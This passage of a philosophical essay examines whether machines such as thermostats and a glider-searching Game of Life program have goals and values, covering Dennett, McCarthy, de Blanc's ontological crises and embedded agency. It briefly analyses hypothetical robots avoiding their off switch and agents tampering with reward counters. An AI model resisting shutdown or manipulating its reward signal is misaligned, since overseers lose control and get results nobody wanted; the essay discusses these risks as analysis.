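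Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. But they also widened the classification to count a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as passively purposeful. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man if sensors and controls guided the car instead of a driver. They observed, too, that a weapon might be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm, an example that distinguishes what a machine pursues from what anyone wanted it to pursue.

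Later theorists tried to define more exactly what the torpedo and the thermostat have in common. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) describes two conditions. A system is *plastic* if it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances along the way. In Ernest Nagel's version, a system in its goal state undergoes a change that would take it out of that state if nothing else changed. The system is goal-directed if its other parts then change to keep it there or bring it back. In the heated room, a window left ajar would eventually lower the temperature to 15°C if the heater kept to its old schedule. Instead, the heater goes from running half the time to running three-quarters of the time.

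A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and a pendulum returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel excluded the pendulum by requiring that the disturbance and the response be independent. The pendulum's displacement fixes the force that pulls it back, whereas anyone can cut the wire between a thermostat and its heater. In the book *Teleology*, Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the ball is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a missile. I think we can accept that and still keep Nagel's distinction, because it matters when we want to change the goal. We can change a thermostat's goal by turning a dial, but we would have to reshape the bowl to change where the ball comes to rest.

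Goals are harder to identify when a system never reaches them. If the window is wide open and the room settles at 17°C, an observer who equated the goal with the outcome would conclude that the thermostat was aiming at 17°C. Israel Scheffler's example was a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. Its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also the hypothesis that it is after a bird. The natural repair is to define the goal by what would happen in other conditions. The cat would pounce if a mouse appeared, and the room would return to between 19 and 21°C if someone shut the window. Tugby argues that the obvious versions of this repair either have counterexamples or become empty. A cat might ignore the mouse because a dog is watching, and adding "unless something stops it" makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Tugby therefore considers treating goal-directedness as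 a real power of the system, irreducible to patterns of behaviour.

For a thermostat, an easier remedy is to open the casing and see where the contacts are set. An account of goals need not be so strictly behaviouristic that it rules this out.

### Three beliefs and one goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy went further and ascribed beliefs to thermostats, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) calls an ascription *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

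McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to his thermostat, which has the same two-degree band as the one above: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language. Worley made a similar point about the letter-counting loop, but McCarthy still thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and a goal to the thermostat.

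McCarthy proposed standards for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once. New beliefs should come from observation or follow plausibly from old ones, the set should be as consistent as possible, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better. A stone therefore gets no beliefs, because an observer can explain everything it does without them.

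McCarthy admitted that the benefit is modest for a single thermostat, whose workings are easy to understand, but larger for thermostats in general, because "it believes the room is too cold" applies equally to a metal strip and a microchip. Describing thermostats as having beliefs can also help with repairs. When his house was too hot upstairs, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, saying that the thermostat still knows the room is cold directs the repairer to the wires rather than the sensor.

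McCarthy expected that two very different sets of beliefs would rarely fit a system of practical interest equally well. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never work unless the message is very short. A thermostat with three states is like a very short message, so his comparison suggests that it will have rival interpretations.

### The intentional stance

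Daniel Dennett's account of belief addresses this problem by distinguishing three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the thing's composition and the laws of physics, such as how much each metal in the thermostat's strip expands. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the thing works as designed. Someone who knows no metallurgy can turn the dial up to 22 and expect the heater to start, although the prediction fails if the contact has corroded.

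An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. The club player reasoned this way in expecting the chess program to save its queen. Tracing the program's electrical states would take far too long, and even its code may be too complicated to follow by hand. The intentional stance requires the further assumption that the program plays sensibly, so the prediction fails when the program has a bug or plays badly.

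Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). On this view, there is no further fact about whether the system *really* believes anything. A person's beliefs have the same basis as a machine's, but they differ in how much the method predicts and how specific the beliefs have to be. Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* adds that the patterns an interpreter finds are objective.

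The thermostat shows how a belief becomes more specific through its connections to the world. An engineer could take the control unit off the wall and connect it to a pump and a float in a water tank. The same internal state that meant "the room is too cold" would now mean "the tank is too low". Nothing in the unit is specific to temperature, so an observer looking at the unit alone can say only that it registers too much or too little of something.

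Dennett then imagined engineers giving the machine a camera that detects people shivering, a microphone through which people can tell it that they're cold, and enough geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December needs heat. They might also let it order fuel from the cheapest supplier and check the house for draughts. If this machine were connected to a water tank instead, it would be very hard to make sense of its states, because nothing about a tank corresponds to shivering or complaints of cold. Each addition leaves fewer ways to interpret the machine's states, until in practice only one remains, although others are always possible in principle. Dennett saw no point in this process at which real representation begins. McCarthy had a similar plan for a popular article. The main idea in *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) is to elaborate a thermostat until it is hard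 to describe what anyone knows about it without mental terms.

The example is good support for the claim that the number of rival interpretations depends on the machine as well as the observer. It is less convincing as an argument that there is no further fact. The two hospital robots behave alike on an ordinary day, but only one of them contains a utility that an engineer can change. Dennett can reply that the difference will appear when the lift breaks down. Still, the difference is a fact about how the machines work, and predicting their behaviour might never reveal it.

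### Keeping thermometers out

If being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them, very simple things may have beliefs. A thermometer's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it believes the room is at 20°C and wants to display the truth. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address this with the philosopher William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them, and *supplemented* interpretationism, on which some background condition must also hold. They read Dennett as requiring that attributing beliefs and desires to the system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

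This condition excludes the thermometer, since "the liquid expands when warm" explains everything it does. It also seems to exclude the ordinary thermostat, because "it switches on at 19 and off at 21" predicts everything that McCarthy's three beliefs predict. Dennett's enriched machine would meet the condition, since no comparably short account of its design would predict which supplier it will call on a cold morning.

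However, how good an explanation is depends on who is using it. A child who knows nothing about thermostats may do best with "it thinks the room is cold", and a sufficiently powerful computer could predict even a person's behavior from physics. It would be odd if a machine stopped having beliefs because its owner learned how it works, so supplemented interpretationists need a way to compare explanations that does not depend on what the observer knows. The most promising way seems to be to compare how short and general the explanations are.

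According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), some researchers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say they only behave as if they were agents. The paper treats the intentional stance as an optional perspective and studies "as-if" agency without deciding what real agency requires.

### Valuing as endorsing one's own desires

Someone who grants that the thermostat has a goal and a belief may still hesitate to say that it *values* warmth. If a window is left open, the heater runs all night and the room never reaches 19°C, but it is hard to see how this is bad for the thermostat. There are several proposals about what is missing.

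On one account, to value something is to endorse one's desire for it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one also wants the desire to stay clean to win. The other has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt called the second kind of addict a *wanton*, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it.

Gary Watson doubted that desires about desires could explain what it is to value something, because they are only more desires, and a person might not care which of those wins either. He distinguished between wanting something and judging it worth having. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking it would be good to do so.

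Worley's remark that a program cannot express its purpose to itself also requires a system to take some view of its own aims. Read literally, this requirement is easy to meet. A programmer could store the description "count a's until the end of the file" in the letter-counting program and have the program check its code against it. If Worley would answer that the program doesn't understand the description, then the program lacks intentionality, and that is the crucial requirement rather than describing its purpose to itself.

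A mindless program could have Frankfurt's structure too. Suppose a heating system has one rule for comfort and another for saving money, and a supervising program records which rule the system follows. Whenever the system follows the comfort rule against the owner's instructions, the supervisor gives that rule less weight. The system now has a state that controls which of its goals it acts on. But the supervisor is a second thermostat that regulates the rules' weights instead of the temperature, and it's hard to see why adding it would make warmth matter to the system. This supports Watson's objection. Watson's own condition is harder to assess. A program can easily keep a score of which action is best, separate from whatever makes it act, but calling that score a *judgement* of worth again assumes that it is about worth.

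Endorsement is also too demanding a condition on valuing. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons. A hungry newborn has no view about which of its desires it should act on, yet being fed surely matters to it. Frankfurt's distinction is more plausible for its original purpose, which was to explain what makes someone a person with free will.

### Valuing as feeling

A simpler answer is that food matters to the newborn because hunger feels bad. On the *hedonic theory* of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, an agent desires something to be true if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems true to it. If "mindless" means lacking consciousness, no mindless program could meet this condition, however complicated.

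Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the theory as an account of desire. They find it conceivable for someone to act purely from duty, with a desire that involves no pleasure. They also argue that if advanced aliens arrived, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. These are good reasons to separate desire from feeling, but weaker reasons to separate *valuing* from feeling, since someone can still hold that nothing matters to aliens who feel nothing.

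Requiring feeling for values is less demanding than requiring endorsement, and infants and many animals easily meet the requirement. Creatures such as insects are harder to classify because people disagree about what, if anything, they experience. The theory also has to count dispositions to feel, since a parent under general anaesthetic feels nothing but still values their child. Its main weakness is practical, because a philosophical zombie feels nothing but behaves exactly like its conscious twin, so no behavioural experiment can show which one has values.

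### Valuing as having something at stake

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity by which living things keep themselves going, distinguish systems by how they exist. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal usually comes from an external observer, with an autonomous system, whose most basic goal is to become and remain a viable whole. Such a system is *precarious*, meaning that it will break down unless it keeps acting. Because some events preserve it and others destroy it, things can go better or worse for it by a standard that no designer supplied. The paper adds that such goals do not require conscious intention.

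In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer a similar view as an alternative to teleosemantic theories that rely on natural selection. On their view, the norms that make error possible for an organism depend on how it maintains itself now, not on what its ancestors did. A Swampman with a working metabolism could then have norms from its first moment.

An ordinary thermostat has nothing at stake, because it will last at least as well in a cold room as in a warm one. If someone put it in an Arctic hut where its own circuits would fail below −40°C, its survival would depend on keeping the hut warm enough. An enactivist would still want more, because the thermostat doesn't produce or repair its own parts. A bacterium does both, so a mindless thing can meet the enactivist's condition, and a machine that rebuilt itself and secured its own power might meet it too.

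Infants and animals also meet the condition, because their bodies maintain themselves even when they can do little else. But the condition may demand too little. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting and vaporising its wax, and nobody thinks that burning matters to the flame. Enactivists can require a more complex organisation than a flame's, but they then have to explain why complexity should turn self-maintenance into caring. They also have to explain how a parent can value a child's life above their own, since the parent's survival doesn't directly explain that value.

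### Valuing as many-sided caring

*Desire homuncularism* develops a late change of mind by Dennett, who suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. This adds a requirement beyond good prediction. The abstract compares a corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but the club's aims shift when members join or leave, because those aims come from what the members want.

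A many-sided goal is also harder to satisfy by a trick. Holding a hot cup against a thermostat will keep the heater off while the room freezes, and someone could appear to satisfy a corporation's profit motive by altering a spreadsheet. To fool a club, someone would have to fool each member about the different things they want. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a rich model of the game, but by this standard its goal is as simple as a thermostat's.

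According to the abstract, a non-biological system could meet the requirement. Part of it is easy to build. Ten room controllers with different set points could bargain over the output of one boiler, and replacing a controller would change the temperature of the whole house. Fooling the system would take a hot cup at each of the ten controllers. Yet ten thermostats do not seem to care about warmth any more than one does. The proposal addresses this by requiring that the parts themselves care, and it holds that the simplest caring arises in processes that actively keep one another going. But then self-maintenance accounts for caring at the lowest level, and the proposal faces the same difficulty with the flame as the enactivists do.

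Resistance to tricks is also a doubtful requirement for valuing something, since infants and simpler organisms can be tricked. A dummy calms a hungry baby for a while, and a bar magnet can lure some bacteria to their death. Being easily fooled about whether you have something doesn't show that you never cared about it.

*Desire homuncularism* suggests that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down, while one that really cares about them would be more likely to fight for them. But a system can resist shutdown without caring. Suppose the calculating hospital robot's model included its off switch. Its chance of delivering the medicine is 0 if it is switched off, and 0.9 if it avoids the person reaching for the switch and takes the lift. The same calculation that made it choose the lift over the ramp would also make it avoid the switch, whether or not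 the delivery mattered to it.

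## A program that searches for gliders, and what happens when its world model changes

The program that cousin_it described to Worley compares possible futures by simulating what a pattern will turn into before building it, whereas a thermostat only responds to the current temperature. One part of the program therefore looks like a model of the world and another looks like a preference, and both are simple enough to describe completely.

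### Cells and gliders

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. The grid changes in steps, and each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If two are on, it stays as it is, and with any other number it will be off. There are no players and nothing is random, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows.

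A square of four live cells never changes. Three live cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical for ever. A *glider* has five live cells, shown here as #:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps, a glider reappears one cell lower and one cell further right, so in an empty grid it travels diagonally forever. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and with enough of them one can build a computer in Life that runs any program. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) quotes William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would have to be three kilometres across.

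### The parts of the program

cousin_it's program runs on a computer of this kind and repeats a short routine:

1. Take the next of the possible starting patterns in a square of 10 × 10 cells.
2. Simulate what that pattern does in an otherwise empty grid.
3. Count the gliders. If there are not exactly 100, go back to the first step.
4. If there are, destroy the computer and leave the winning pattern in its place.

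Each of the 100 cells can be on or off, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all. cousin_it said that one could implement the program now without any difficulty of principle. One could write it now, but running it to completion would be impractical.

The "ontology" is the stored grid and the update rule, and the "values" are the test in the third step. Gliders don't clearly belong to either, because the update rule is defined only in terms of cells. The simplest way to count gliders is to give the program a list of the sixteen forms a glider can take, four for each direction of travel, and have it search for those forms surrounded by empty cells. If someone deleted the list, the simulation would run as before. The program distinguishes gliders from other clumps of cells only because its test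 is about them.

The test also needs a time limit, which cousin_it didn't mention. A pattern might have 100 gliders at step 5,000 and then lose two in a collision, or produce one more after a million steps. Without a limit, the program could run for ever on a single pattern. Life can run any computation, so asking whether a pattern will ever produce another glider can amount to asking whether some program will ever stop, and no method answers that for every program. There are finitely many 10 × 10 patterns, so a table of correct answers exists, but that doesn't give the program a way to work it out.

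Suppose the programmer therefore asks for exactly 100 gliders at step 10,000. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the simulation now needs only a square of 20,010 cells a side. But the limit also changes which patterns the program selects. A pattern with 100 gliders at step 10,000 passes even if they all collide one step later, while a pattern that settles into 100 permanent gliders at step 12,000 may fail. The description "It wants 100 gliders" is incomplete because it omits the step number, which the programmer added to save computing time.

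The stored grid is a much better candidate for a representation than the counter in Worley's loop. In the loop, the same byte could be an "a" or a slash, and nothing used the count. In the glider program, the actuator (the part that builds the chosen pattern) turns each stored 1 into a live cell, so anyone who reads the 1s as dead cells will wrongly predict what the actuator builds. The simulation can also be wrong, because it assumes an empty grid, but the real grid contains the computer until the last moment. If the self-destruction leaves a few live cells behind, they may run into the growing pattern and change the number of gliders.

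A programmer still built the actuator, so someone who requires original intentionality may not be convinced. The program also has nothing at stake in the enactivists' sense, because it succeeds by destroying itself.

### Search against a stored answer

Suppose someone has already run the search and found a winning pattern. A second program could store this pattern as a list of 100 bits, write it into the grid and destroy itself. The same gliders would fly off, even though the second program contains no grid, update rule or test of its own.

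| Attribution | Searching program | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| It will leave a pattern that makes 100 gliders | True | True |
| It represents how Life works | Yes | No |
| It chooses among patterns | Yes | No, it holds only one |
| If an engineer changes 100 to 90, it will look for 90 | Yes | It contains no 100 to change |
| Given the rule of a different automaton, it will look for a pattern that works there | Yes | It has nowhere to put the rule |

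"It wants 100 gliders" predicts the result equally well for both programs. But as with the two hospital robots, the label "values" fits only the program that calculates. An engineer has to run a new search to get a different answer from the other program.

Neither program takes any input, so from outside they differ only in how long they wait before acting. Even if an engineer let users type in the number of gliders they want, a table with an answer for every number that a 10 × 10 pattern can reach by step 10,000 would match the searching program on every request.

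In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) used the possibility of such pairs to argue that intelligence depends on internal processing as well as behaviour. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, and still process information differently. His example was a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that reply works for conversation, it doesn't help with gliders. The complete table behaves just as the search does, so we can learn which of them has a model of Life only by examining their internal processing.

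A search produced the stored answer, but it ran earlier and on another machine. Similarly, the magnetic bacterium swims along the field without comparing directions, because selection among its ancestors favored those that swam in a useful direction. If teleosemantics is right, a stored answer can therefore have a function, and fail at it, without containing a preference that an engineer could find and edit.

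### When a pattern is real

Worley replied to cousin_it that people read the ontology and values into the program. Dennett, who also argues from the Game of Life, gives an account of when such a reading is more than something people project onto the program.

Dennett begins with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few mistakes, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the mistakes. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone ever finds it. People's eyes and interests may affect which patterns they notice, but not which patterns exist.

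A glider meets this standard easily. Recording a 100 × 100 window for 200 steps takes 2 million bits. If a single glider crosses an otherwise empty window, 14 bits are enough for its starting position and 4 more for its form and direction, plus one general statement of how gliders move. A list of the five starting live cells plus the update rule would also be short and would reproduce every frame, so the glider description mostly saves computation. Finding the glider at step 200 from the rule requires updating 2 million cells, while someone who knows about gliders can divide 200 by 4 and move it 50 cells.

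Dennett's main example is a Life computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knows this can usually predict white's next move by working out the best one, while someone who knows only Life's rule would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Predicting from the intentional stance can fail because the computer may not play the best move, or because stray debris may break it.

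John McCarthy had used Life for a similar purpose in an unpublished 1975 note, *The "Life" cellular automaton*. He imagined several computers in one Life grid, each of which knows the rule and the entire starting pattern. McCarthy thought that if their goals required them to cooperate and compete, they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another. Each could in principle calculate what the others would do, but not in time to use the answer. So the need for such descriptions comes from limited computing power, which any observer inside the grid would share with us.

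By Dennett's standard, "it is looking for 100 gliders" describes a real pattern in the searching program, because it lets us predict what a configuration of trillions of cells will leave behind. But the description is barely shorter than the program's own code, which is only a few lines long, and it doesn't let us predict which pattern the search will find. "It wants 100 gliders" summarizes the outcome of the stored-answer program equally well. The two programs differ when we apply Dennett's standard to what happens inside them, since "it is now testing pattern 4,017" summarizes an enormous amount of activity in the first computer but describes nothing in the second.

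### Can any pattern pass?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that Dennett's standard cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones, because any data set is the sum of whatever pattern we choose and a remainder we can call noise. Oceanographers routinely divide the height of the sea this way into a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator due to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and local differences such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. When they study one of these patterns, they treat the others as noise.

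McAllister adds that how well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise that happens to accompany it. Changing the other causes at work could make a bogus pattern compress the data better than a real one. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. On that view, calling a program's "values" a real pattern would not distinguish them from any other pattern.

Part of the answer is that exceptions take bits to describe. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) adds the length of a model to the length of what it gets wrong. Its example is the string 0110111001101110, which takes 16 bits to copy out. "Repeat 01" takes 2 bits for the block and gets 10 digits wrong, so at one bit per error, and not counting the word "repeat", the total is 2 + 10 = 12 bits. A random string of 16 digits will match about half the digits by luck,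 so using it as the model takes about 16 + 8 = 24 bits, more than copying. One can always split the data into an arbitrary pattern and noise, but this usually makes the description longer.

McAllister's remaining argument, about changing the noise, is easier to answer because a glider is more than a regularity in one recording. We can prove from Life's rule that a glider with enough empty space around it will move one cell diagonally every four steps. If someone fills the grid with debris, gliders will become rare and hard to spot, but the proof will still hold.

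Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, makes the same division for fluids. A large collection of atoms approximately obeys the equations of fluid flow, and this is a mathematical fact with nothing pragmatic about it. Usefulness matters when we choose which objects to talk about in describing that flow. Eric Steinhart proposes a similar condition for Life: a process contains an object such as a glider if a rule independent of the rule for cells generates it.

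McAllister would not generally allow this appeal to a known rule, because patterns in data are supposed to tell us what structures the world has. That restriction is fair for physics, but in Life we write the rule ourselves, and in the glider program we also write the code, so we don't have to infer either from a recording. His objection is stronger against claims about systems we know only from their behaviour.

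According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complicated the interpretation it needs. As a warning, he cites a brain scan of a dead salmon in which researchers found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. The glider program needs little interpretation, because we only need to know where its memory holds the grid and which signal starts the actuator.

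But real patterns need not be unique, so two rival attributions can be equally objective. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman's beliefs differently. Both predict her well over the years, and each treats his failed predictions as noise, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

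### Carrying a utility function to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), the paper at the centre of the 2018 exchange, examines what happens to an agent's goals when the agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

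One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility on the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises a reward signal that it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and the agent may find a way to manipulate the signal that stands in for them. A glider program built this way would try to make a counter read 100, and tampering with the counter might be easier than finding the pattern.

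De Blanc's alternative is to translate the utility function. His procedure covers models with a finite number of hidden states. An agent sends signals to its motors and receives signals from its sensors, and a model with n states consists of two kinds of table:

- For each action x, a table Tˣ with n rows and n columns gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state.
- A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

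The utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old model, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities. If a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state worth 1 and a 0.3 probability of corresponding to one worth 0, it is worth 0.7.

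De Blanc wants the choice of φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. φ should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly match them if their structures are almost the same. He also introduces a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. Start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should expect the same sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

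Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Σₓ means a sum over all actions. D compares two tables column by column using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly the probabilities q approximate the true probabilities p. It is 0 when they agree and infinite if q rules out something that can happen. (The formula as printed has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows the paper's explanation.)

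De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

A simple program began with random maps and improved them by small changes. It got stuck at several different solutions, so de Blanc took the best of ten runs:

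| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows de Blanc's result, which most people would expect, since the agent still goes to the right end. The match is less exact in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from new square 3 always arrives at square 4, but the translated prediction gives this only a 36% chance and gives square 5 about 50%. The match splits the middle square between two old squares because matching it with old square 2 alone would imply that one step left leads to the left end.

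The last row applies de Blanc's map to a different goal, which is to stand one place short of the right end. The middle square is now worth almost half as much as success. Perhaps that is reasonable, since the agent would be nearly there, but the programmer may have wanted the agent at one exact spot. Nobody chose this value, which comes from the best compromise between two models of a corridor.

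### When every cell turns out to be a large pattern

The glider program cousin_it described cannot have an ontological crisis, because it never revises its model. Suppose an engineer adds a part that can replace the model, and in the new model each "cell" is a large pattern on a much finer grid.

The OTCA metapixel, which Brice Due completed in 2006, is a Life pattern of 2,048 by 2,048 cells that behaves like a single cell. Neighbouring metapixels exchange signals, and every 35,328 steps each one turns on or off according to Life's rule. A large enough array of them runs Life with metapixels as its cells.

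The program's goal was 100 gliders, but "glider" could now mean two things. A large glider consists of five live metapixels and takes 141,312 steps of the fine grid to move one metapixel diagonally. A small glider consists of five live cells of the fine grid. Even metapixels that are off use small gliders as internal signals, so if small gliders count, a region that the program previously classified as empty already contains a great many.

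Most people would say that the program should go on making large gliders, since those are what it was making all along. De Blanc's requirements do not by themselves imply this. The old and new models are both infinite grids that obey Life's rule, so matching each fine cell with one old cell preserves the structure exactly, and under that match the small gliders are the ones that count. De Blanc's formula covers only finite models, but his requirement that identical structures match exactly also favors this match.

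Sensors and actuators can break the tie. If the program has a sensor that reports whether one particular old cell is on, the reading depends on a whole metapixel in the new model, so a map from single fine cells to single old cells will get the reading wrong. An actuator that switches whole metapixels would be further evidence against the small gliders. The time steps still don't match, since one old step takes 35,328 new ones. De Blanc leaves models with different time steps for others to work out. One could compare one step of the old model with 35,328 steps of the new one, but someone has to choose that comparison.

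A worse problem is that almost no state of the fine grid is an array of working metapixels. The old model has no state for a lone small glider crossing a gap in the array, or for a metapixel with half its machinery missing. The map φ must still assign every new state a probability distribution over old states, so these strange states get utilities too. An agent that can build things on the fine grid may then find that one of them has a very high utility. We can calculate which map makes the total smallest, but not whether a broken metapixel with the same utility as 100 gliders is any good to the person who wanted gliders.

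### What the procedure requires

The procedure in de Blanc's paper uses tables of probabilities, a list of utilities and a search for the best maps. A computer carried it out, although Worley held that the paper makes no sense without minds. The paper defines an agent as any person or *thing* that acts to achieve a goal. It says that goals may involve anything the agent is "aware" of, but the formula doesn't include awareness.

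People's judgement does matter in deciding what counts as a good translation. De Blanc counts the corridor result as a success because it "agrees with our intuitions", and suggests studying how human beings reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. So Worley was right that the standard has to come from outside the mathematics. But the designer needs that judgement, not the program. A program with a badly chosen formula would translate its utility function just as easily, and then pursue something nobody wanted.

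In his draft, Worley warned that methods of this kind would probably fail on an AGI without a mind, because they would address mechanisms that it doesn't have. The two glider programs suggest that De Blanc's procedure depends instead on whether the system contains an explicit model and a utility defined on it. The procedure could be applied to the searching program, which may have no mind but has a model to replace and a test to translate. It can't begin on the program that stores its answer, because that program has no model or test.

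### Values defined at a higher level

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) return to ontological crises as one of several open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store an exact model of it and has to use high-level models, with objects like tables and chairs. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in such models. That is why a person can learn that chairs are mostly empty space and still want one to sit on.

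For the glider program, this suggests defining the test in terms of gliders as travelling objects rather than their cells. The program could then learn about metapixels without changing what it counts, provided that its high-level model still applied to the large gliders and not the small ones. This would make the crisis less frequent but would not remove it. The program would still need to recognise gliders in whatever lower-level model it adopted, and its old list of sixteen arrangements of cells wouldn't help until someone had defined what counts as a cell in that model.

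In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant say that they would also like to know what happens to values when the *high* level changes radically. This could happen to the glider program even if it learned nothing new about cells. Suppose it could predict the grid more efficiently by treating a stream of gliders as one object, much as people speak of a river instead of its drops. A hundred gliders might then be one stream or four, and "exactly 100" would no longer have an obvious translation. Wallace is content for physicists to use whichever of two equally good descriptions suits the task. But the choice matters for an agent whose utility depends on the number of objects, because it may act differently under each description.

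Demski and Garrabrant also consider a capable AI that tries to help a toddler. The toddler may have a goal, but it may depend on a picture of the world that the AI can see makes no sense. The AI might be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way. An engineer who translates the glider program's test has a similar freedom, since maps that favour small gliders and maps that favour large ones both preserve something the old program did.

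## Whether a rock can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals

An engineer has some freedom in translating the glider program's test, but the program's code limits which translations make sense. Some philosophers have argued that there is no such limit, and that under a suitable mapping a rock runs the glider program or any other program. If they are right, saying what a program represents or wants may tell us nothing about it, since the same description would be true of a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) opens with the question of what principled difference separates a rock from a calculator.

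### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument before rejecting it. A *finite automaton* has a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. He argues as follows that a rock runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07:

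1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No two of these sets overlap.
3. Count the rock as being in A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and as being in B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

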